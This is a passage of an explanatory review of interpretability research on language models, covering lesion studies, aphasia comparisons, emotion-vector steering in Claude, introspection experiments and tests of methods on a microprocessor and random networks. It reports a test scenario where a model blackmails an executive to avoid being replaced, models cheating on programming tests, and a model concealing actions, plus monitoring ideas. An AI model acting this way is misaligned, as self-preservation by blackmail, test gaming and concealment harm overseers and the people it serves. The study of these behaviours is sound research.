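However, large activations alone would not get a unit selected, because t divides the difference in averages by the spread. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Its t is about 11. If all its activations were 20 times as large, the averages would be 40 and 20, the standard deviation would be 20, and t would still be about 11. But the selection could still include some outliers that respond differently to sentences and non-words, and removing a few of them might be enough to cause the damage. The collapse of Gemma-2B after the loss of 46 units fits this explanation. Removing a random 0.5% of the same model's units had almost no effect on SyntaxGym, but removing a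 random 1% lowered its score by 14 points, perhaps because the larger sets sometimes included an outlier. Repeating the lesions with known outliers left in place would test this explanation directly.

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network by comparing five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. For each task, they searched each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. This checks that the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas a lesion only shows that something in the damaged part was necessary.

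If the models had a single language network, circuits for different formal tasks should share many connections. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with 100 connections each and 20 in common would score 20/180, or 0.11. The median score for two formal tasks was 0.15, only slightly higher than the 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one.

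Hanna and colleagues did find some separation when they ran one task's circuit on another, since circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. They conclude that formal tasks may share some mechanisms, but that a unified language network "remains elusive".

### Arithmetic and other people's beliefs

Neuroscientists have localizers for other abilities too. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. Another contrasts stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map to find the theory of mind network. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

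When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried these localizers on ten models, they found signs of a specialised network for difficult reasoning in three and for theory of mind in four. Some of the same researchers later ran a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion weights. They removed the 1% of units that a localizer ranked highest and compared the effect with removing 15 random sets of the same size and with removing the 1% of units with the lowest activation.

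Across three theory of mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the baselines. On a benchmark of written maths problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. The lowest-ranked units were evidently active, since setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. Their activations may have been strongly negative, which would make removing them a less neutral baseline than it sounds.

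The comparison between tasks is harder to dismiss. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing the units found by the arithmetic localizer reduced the models' accuracy more than removing those found by the theory of mind localizer. A double dissociation would require each set to matter most for its own task. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localizers need more varied material, since the theory of mind contrast uses only ten stories of each kind.

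### Choosing neurons by their effect

The strongest evidence for separate networks comes from a study that dropped the localizer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" before a verb. They then scored every MLP neuron by

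(z − z′) × g,

where z and z′ are its activations on the two prompts, and g is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. For example, a neuron with activations of 5 and 1 and a g of 0.2 scores 0.8. A neuron with an activation of 5 on both prompts scores 0, however much the model needs it.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on different tasks.

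| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the double dissociation that earlier studies had not found. After a language lesion, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly. After a lesion to the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

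Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could also make them use the same neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation. The match with human brain networks is less certain, because many of these tasks haven't yet been given to people in a brain scanner.

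The result is compatible with the finding that a model without its language units can't do anything. Han and colleagues selected neurons that distinguish between two readable prompts, such as a singular and a plural. Neurons that a model needs to read either prompt score close to zero, so they stay intact. The study therefore shows that grammatical distinctions and reasoning depend on mostly different neurons, but not that a model could reason without being able to process text. The choice of neurons probably matters more here than the kind of lesion, since Han and colleagues got similar results whether they set activations to zero or to their averages.

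### How lesions mislead

Even a carefully chosen lesion can make a part seem more important than it is. Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues showed this in songbirds in 2015. Temporarily silencing the brain area Nif severely disrupted the birds' learned songs, which suggested that Nif was essential for singing. But when the researchers destroyed Nif, the birds recovered their songs within days. Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls song. The sudden loss of those signals disrupted HVC, which then adjusted to working without them.

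A trained model with fixed weights can't adjust over several days. Its later layers receive abnormal input every time it runs, so researchers can't wait for the side effects to fade and see which deficits remain.

Lesions can also make a part look less important than it is. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated during the same run. They called this the Hydra effect. It is a form of self-repair, which makes interventions on circuits difficult to interpret. Self-repair may also have kept the losses between domains in the table above small, because other neurons could have compensated for the ones the researchers disturbed.

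Some of the compensation comes from rescaling and needs no backup mechanism. Most models divide the residual stream by its overall size before each layer receives it. Ignoring a constant factor, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so the next layer receives the second number as 4/5 = 0.8. If a lesion sets the first number to zero, the length falls to 4 and the next layer receives the second number as 1. Its influence grows by a quarter even though the lesion didn't change it.

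When the removed unit is an outlier, the same arithmetic causes damage instead. In (60, 4), the second number becomes about 0.07. Without the 60, it becomes 1, about 15 times as large. Every other number in that activation would grow by the same factor, so removing one unit could disturb everything the next layer does. In a lesion study of a microprocessor, it was similarly hard to tell what a damaged part normally does.

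### Damaged models and stroke patients

Comparisons with aphasia use the kind of error as well as the amount of damage. Fridriksson's study used LLaVA, a vision-language model with 13 billion weights. The team added random noise to one layer at a time and had the model name pictures and complete sentences. They then predicted a brain lesion from the model's errors and compared it with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predicted lesion matched those patients' lesions better than those of randomly chosen patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

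This is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because the comparison used only the model's errors. The formulas that predicted lesions from those errors came from patient data, and the team checked the predictions against patients with similar errors. An invented list of human-like errors would probably pass the same test.

The model's mistakes of meaning, such as "goat" for "sheep", were most common after damage to the middle layers. Mistakes of sound, such as "sheeb", were much rarer than in patients. Fridriksson's team suggests this is because the model works with tokens and does not assemble words from sounds.

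Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, reached a stronger conclusion with data from 278 patients. For each patient, they searched many possible model lesions for one that reproduced the patient's mix of responses, and they matched all seven response categories for 79.5% of patients. By contrast, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, found that the errors of damaged models do not really resemble human aphasia. They tested the models with *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), a clinical test adapted for systems that only read and write, and concluded that language models and the brain are organised in fundamentally different ways.

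These findings are compatible. If researchers can choose from a large number of lesions, they may find a match for almost any patient, even if most lesions produce errors that no patient makes. A match shows that damage to the model can have human-like effects, but not that it usually does. The studies also used different models and tasks. Naming a picture takes only a word, which leaves less room for strange errors than connected text does.

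*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether lesions found by searching have the same effect elsewhere. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical; Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense; and output that resembles no human disorder. They searched for attention heads whose removal made a model sound like a patient with aphasia when it retold *Cinderella* or explained how to make a sandwich. Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. One damaged Llama model began its story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

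On other prompts, the same lesions still damaged the models' language, but almost never in the same way. The lesions for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions for the two types also shared far more heads than chance would predict. The search therefore found combinations of heads that produced the right symptoms in one answer, not separate parts of the model responsible for grammar and meaning.

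The researchers also steered undamaged models, using the contrast between transcripts from patients and healthy speakers. Steering carried over to new prompts much better than lesions did. The classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models after lesions.

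## Stimulating concepts and emotions inside Claude

Besides removing part of a network to see what it can no longer do, researchers can stimulate a part to see what happens when it is more active than usual. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak electrical currents to the brains of awake patients to learn which tissue to spare. Depending on where he put the electrode, a patient might move a hand, hear music or become unable to speak. Patients whose hands moved tended to say that Penfield, not they, had caused the movement.

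Researchers can similarly intervene on a language model by steering it. They can also ask the model whether it notices the intervention, though its answers are harder to interpret than those of Penfield's patients.

In May 2024 Anthropic turned up a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge, and when someone asked what it imagined it looked like, it described the bridge. Anthropic had not changed the prompt or retrained the model. Earlier recordings had shown that the feature responded to the bridge, and the demonstration showed that it also influenced what the model wrote. This feature's effect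 was easy to spot, but it is harder to work out what a feature does when it affects a model's decisions.

### Directions for 171 emotions

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

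The researchers chose the labels at the start, unlike with a sparse autoencoder. That makes the vectors easy to use, but the method will return a direction for almost any word, even if the model doesn't organise its processing around that concept.

The researchers therefore checked the vectors in several ways. In a large and varied collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly connected with its emotion. Emotional vocabulary alone could explain this, so they also used prompts that differed only in a number. In these prompts, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

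Researchers gave Claude pairs of tasks from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The activity of the emotion vectors strongly predicted which task it preferred. Steering the model with a pleasant emotion while it read an option increased its preference for that option.

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated this first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hong also found emotion vectors that responded to changing numbers and correlated with preferences. So the vectors are not unique to Claude, and a model does not have to be very large to have them.

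### Desperation and blackmail

The best-known experiment used a test scenario in which the model is Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. The vector's activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

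To test whether the vector influenced the decision, the researchers steered the model with it. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time across similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72% with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% with steering the other way. Its wording suggests that the researchers steered with both vectors at once, but Anthropic describes separate tests, in which adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

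Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail might therefore make a very angry model look safer than a moderately angry one. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

In a second set of experiments, the model was given programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet without cheating. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. The model cheated more often when steered towards desperation and less often when steered towards calm.

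When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so a reader might see nothing wrong. Anthropic suggests that developers could watch for spikes in such vectors as an early warning.

The study found that the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write. It did not find a lasting mood. While Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's own at the end. The "desperate" vector was also active earlier in the blackmail test, when the model read the executive's desperate emails, so its activity alone does not show whose desperation it represents. Anthropic also says explicitly that the results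 do not show that the model feels anything.

### Emotions or situations

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think Anthropic's term for these patterns, "functional emotions", is too strong. An emotion such as fear changes what people say, but it also narrows their attention, speeds up some decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. The same emotion also produces varying patterns of brain activity, so Goldenberg and Gross regard a consistent "fear" vector as a learned representation of the word's meaning.

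Goldenberg and Gross's claim that the model shows no narrowing of attention goes further than the evidence. A transformer's structure is fixed, but it calculates its attention patterns from its activations, so an emotion vector could change what later layers attend to. Researchers could measure whether steering towards fear makes the model draw more heavily on threatening parts of the text, and how long this lasts. Goldenberg and Gross say evidence of a sustained change across several systems would persuade them.

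*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for safety, which is that the vectors may represent the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left, and look emotional because people describe such situations in emotional language. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, similarly notes that emotion words let people describe situations as well as feelings compactly.

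Suppose two numbers, (3, 4), describe a situation, and the emotion vector is (1, 0). The vector captures only the first number, and steering along it changes only that number. If the second number drives some kind of bad behaviour, a monitor based on the emotion vector will not detect it.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In those tests, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them, but desperation, an unpleasant emotion, rose before the model cheated. A vector for a perfectionist personality, which isn't an emotion, restrained the model as one for paranoia did. Peiris thinks both may put the model in a situation that calls for caution. In another case, "hopeful" and "satisfied" became active as the model presented an incorrect proof.

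Some of these results are consistent with an explanation based on emotion, since people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, and fear can make someone careful while desperation makes them reckless. But the perfectionist result suggests that something broader than emotion is involved.

Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion vectors were active when Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic reported features for concealment and strategic manipulation in those episodes, but not the activity of the emotion vectors. If the vectors were flat, monitoring for desperation would miss some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch.

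### Asking a model whether it notices

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Such reports are usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey injected a known concept so that he could compare the model's report with it.

To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On the injection trials, he added a concept vector to one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

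A model with an injected "bread" vector tends to write about bread anyway, and could then infer from its own text that something had happened. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said yes before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The 20% may be a slight overestimate because Lindsey chose the best of many settings, with 50 trials at each.

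Lindsey tested whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes by using the same vectors with 20 questions whose right answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often. To check whether it might claim to detect a thought just to talk about the concept, he told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

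The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal, though. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without first explaining injected thoughts. Injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

Another experiment resembles Penfield's. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Penfield's patients could tell that the movement wasn't theirs, but the injection led the model to claim a word it had not chosen. The experiment also shows that the model uses its earlier activations to judge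 whether it intended something.

### Repeating the test on open models

Other researchers have repeated the test on models with published weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in detail, including a version with the direction for refusing requests removed.

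| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6 to 53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3 to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3 to 31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7 to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal direction (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

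The basic result has therefore held up, but the models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. In Qwen, about 75% of the wrong guesses were "apple", which is unrelated to most of the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model named the concept much less often. This suggests that it usually produces the right word only because the steering keeps pushing it towards that word.

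Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some features in later layers promote a default answer of "no". Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress those later features, which makes "no" less likely. Naming the concept depends on largely separate components in later layers.

They also found that the ability comes from training done after the initial text-prediction stage. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on 42% of trials that had none, and no more often on trials that had one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

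Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh et al. added a third kind of trial, which used an odd prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often called these trials injections, even after being told explicitly how the two differ. A simple alarm triggered by unusually large activations could also detect many injections without monitoring its own thoughts.

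*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and does not just translate it directly into an answer. Much of this dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. On either view, a yes from these models is evidence that their internal state was unusual, but only weak evidence of the cause.

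### Controls for steering

Steering experiments need controls because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the experimenter adds a vector of length 40 at a right angle to it. The sum has a length of about 41, so after the usual rescaling, the original activation reaches the next layer at about a quarter of its normal strength.

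One control is to add random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Lindsey found that random vectors produced no detections at the strengths that worked best for concepts. To produce any, they had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he used for his main results, and even then the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. So the length of the added vector can't explain the main result.

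Random directions are a fairly weak control, though, because a network may hardly use most of them. A vector of equal length for a different concept or emotion is a stricter one. In the blackmail tests, the calm and desperation vectors had opposite effects, which is hard to explain as a general disturbance. Anthropic's summary does not mention random directions.

Researchers also need to test several strengths, in both directions if possible. The anger result would look different if only one strength had been tested. Lindsey's models usually missed weak injections and became incoherent under strong ones, so a single badly chosen strength could have hidden the effect.

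The third check is for general damage. A steered model may stop blackmailing because it is too confused to write an email, so a blackmail rate of 0% is reassuring only if the model can still do the rest of its job. Lederman and Mahowald excluded garbled and off-topic answers before calculating their detection rates, and kept settings at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. This makes sense for their question, but a developer using steering in a product would also need to count the excluded answers.

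Control questions for self-reports must resemble the real question. A model could pass questions about breathing underwater and still be biased when asked about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as when asked about itself, so they excluded those layers from later experiments. Even at one of the better settings, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, but these rates show how much of its raw reporting rate can come from the prompt.

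Researchers can also ask for more than a yes or no. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) asked models which of several sentences contained the injection, and which of two injections was stronger. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers partly reflect a general shift towards yes, but that a test with ten sentences avoids this problem.

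### Using a model's reports as data

Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that a model says yes on 20% of those trials and never on the others. A yes then means that the trial contained an injection. A researcher learns almost nothing from a no, because it lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

A denial can also conceal information that the model has. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama answered "no" on injection trials, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this difference. Removing Gemma's refusal direction made it report far more injections, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. A model's reports about itself therefore depend partly on how its developer wants it to talk.

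When a model reports on an injected concept, the details it adds deserve less trust than its answer about whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected the injection and identified the concept. Models can also describe their own processing wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it adds numbers. People invent explanations for their own behaviour too, and psychologists study those explanations as behaviour instead of relying on them as descriptions of its causes. Researchers can treat a model's reports the same way, with the advantage that they can check them against the model's activations.

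If models can detect steering, they may also behave differently because of it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that even much smaller models can learn to detect it reliably. A model may detect the steering and still follow it, but researchers who steer a model to stop it from recognising a test cannot assume that the model won't detect the steering.

### The moral standing of the subject

Olah's 2021 list of advantages left open whether networks might one day deserve moral consideration. That question is harder to put off when researchers activate a representation of desperation to see what a model will do. If the model felt anything like desperation, the harm would multiply across the thousands of trials that researchers can easily run.

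There is no good evidence that Claude feels the emotions these vectors represent. The same vectors become active when Claude writes about a fictional character, and an author can describe despair without feeling it. The introspection results don't settle the question either. Lindsey explains that under some theories a being must represent its own mental states to be conscious, while under others consciousness requires a biological body and such representations would be irrelevant. He thinks his results might count as evidence that models have information available for reasoning and report, which philosophers call access consciousness, but they are not direct evidence of subjective experience. He advises against strong conclusions, but adds that people may have to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration before philosophers agree.

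An experimenter can ask a human volunteer whether a procedure hurts and stop if it does. A model's answer is much less useful because training affects what it says about itself, so a denial is weak evidence. Researchers have therefore started to examine activations too. Peiris reports that Anthropic's welfare assessment of Mythos Preview applied emotion vectors and autoencoder features to the model's answers about its own circumstances. The results are difficult to interpret. On tasks the model preferred, emotion vectors correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but not consistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22), so Anthropic concluded that they tracked engagement rather than enjoyment.

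Others have proposed precautions that do not require solving this problem. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues recommended that AI companies acknowledge the question publicly, assess their models for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases and to interview them before retiring them. These measures cover how the company deploys and retires its models, but not what its researchers may do to them in experiments.

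## Testing the methods on a microprocessor and on random networks

Researchers who lesion or steer a language model usually have no independent way to find out how it works, so a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. They can check a method by using it where they already know the answer. Some have tested methods on a computer chip, which engineers understand completely, and others on neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In both cases, common methods produced results that would have looked like discoveries in a brain or a trained network.

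### A chip running three games

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Others had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. This wiring map, or connectome, was accurate enough to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and the simulation made it possible to record every transistor at every moment.

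Engineers already have a good explanation of how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Its adders are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead someone to this explanation.

They began with lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

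Those 186 transistors aren't necessarily specific to *Donkey Kong*. Suppose one of them belongs to a circuit that shifts the digits of a number one place to the left, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that uses this instruction before its first frame. Lesioning the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistor does the same job for any program that shifts digits. Someone who knew nothing about computers might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", wrongly inferring what it does from which behaviour fails without it. Testing a fourth game that shifts digits before its first frame would reveal the mistake.

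Recording single transistors was also misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted how often a transistor fired against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably comes from differences between stages of a game. If a game runs different code for a dark title screen and a bright playing field, any transistor that the playing field code uses more will appear tuned to bright pixels.

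The analyses of larger areas found plenty of structure:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Some groups did reflect a shared function, such as storing a value.
- Average activity in different regions showed distinct rhythms, much like recordings from a brain. In the chip, these are by-products of the computation.
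- Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction, and in *Donkey Kong* it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.
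- Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six components. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

When researchers find a match like the last one in a brain, they often take it as a sign that the variable matters to how the brain works. The chip does have a clock, but knowing this explains very little about how it adds two numbers.

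### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording raise the main objections themselves, including that they chose poor tasks. A video game uses many operations at once, and they simulated little more than the start of each game. If they had made the chip repeat a single sum, the lesions might have picked out the adder. This is a fair criticism of the lesion results. People who study language models can do better, because two prompts that differ in one word isolate a step far more cleanly than two video games. Jonas and Kording reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since almost no behaviour uses only one kind of computation.

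The other objection is that a chip is not a learned system. People designed the 6502 with few spare parts, so 44% of its transistors are essential to all three games. Brains and trained networks spread work across many units and tolerate the loss of some more easily, so methods that summarise whole populations may work better on them than on the chip. Jonas and Kording answer that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of part, no noise and only a few thousand units.

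The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. The chip is poor evidence about how well a six-component summary would describe a trained network. But the tuning to brightness arose because two things varied together, and the "Donkey Kong transistor" arose because one part serves many purposes, and both conditions are common in learned systems. Jonas and Kording also did not try copying activity from one run into another. If someone copied the contents of a register between runs and the sum changed accordingly, they would learn more about the register than by breaking it.

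Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on trained artificial networks instead, since these have more in common with brains. Nobody knows in advance how such a network works, and she considers this an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. She requires a method to produce a prediction that a further experiment can check.

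Suppose that a network classifies handwritten digits and ignores several kinds of visual noise. An analysis might separate its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If that is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate. Lindsay would grade each method on each network by how far it gets:

1. The results are empty or nobody can interpret them.
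2. They offer some intuition but do not suggest an experiment.
3. They suggest a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms them.

She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including the failures. Some tools would be hard to test this way. Most artificial networks have no random variation from trial to trial and no brain-like oscillations, so researchers would have to add these first, and the results would depend on how they did it.

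### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

The error came from running many tests without allowing for their number. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests is

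1 − 0.95^m,

which is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. A scanner measures many thousands of points. With 50,000 points and a much stricter false alarm rate of 0.1%, a researcher should still expect about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 50,000 tests, each one would have to reach 0.0001%.

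*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the main components of each layer's activations and whether the review was positive. With 12 layers and, say, 20 components per layer, they would run 240 tests and expect 12 to pass at the 5% level by chance. They found correlations, as they intended, and expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them.

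They also trained a simple probe on the same activations, and it predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem, because the probe's success need not be luck. Even a random network turns the word "awful" into a fairly consistent pattern, so a sentence's average activation still carries traces of its words. The probe can learn that some of these traces go with bad reviews. The information about sentiment comes from the text and the probe's training, and BERT only passes it along.

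### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can make a random network look meaningful for a similar reason. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of the models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest.

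Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described each feature from the text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in other passages. For the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. For the smallest model, the descriptions from random networks scored lower. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

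Simple arithmetic shows why the random weights may do so little harm. Suppose that text contains sparse features with strengths z, and that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The features keep their strengths and change only in direction, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps keep this sparse structure and may even strengthen it.

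The features were different, however. One feature in a random network responded to the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. A feature in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

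Autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models. The usual scores don't show this because a feature for one word is very easy to describe. Good feature descriptions alone could therefore mostly reflect the text.

### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

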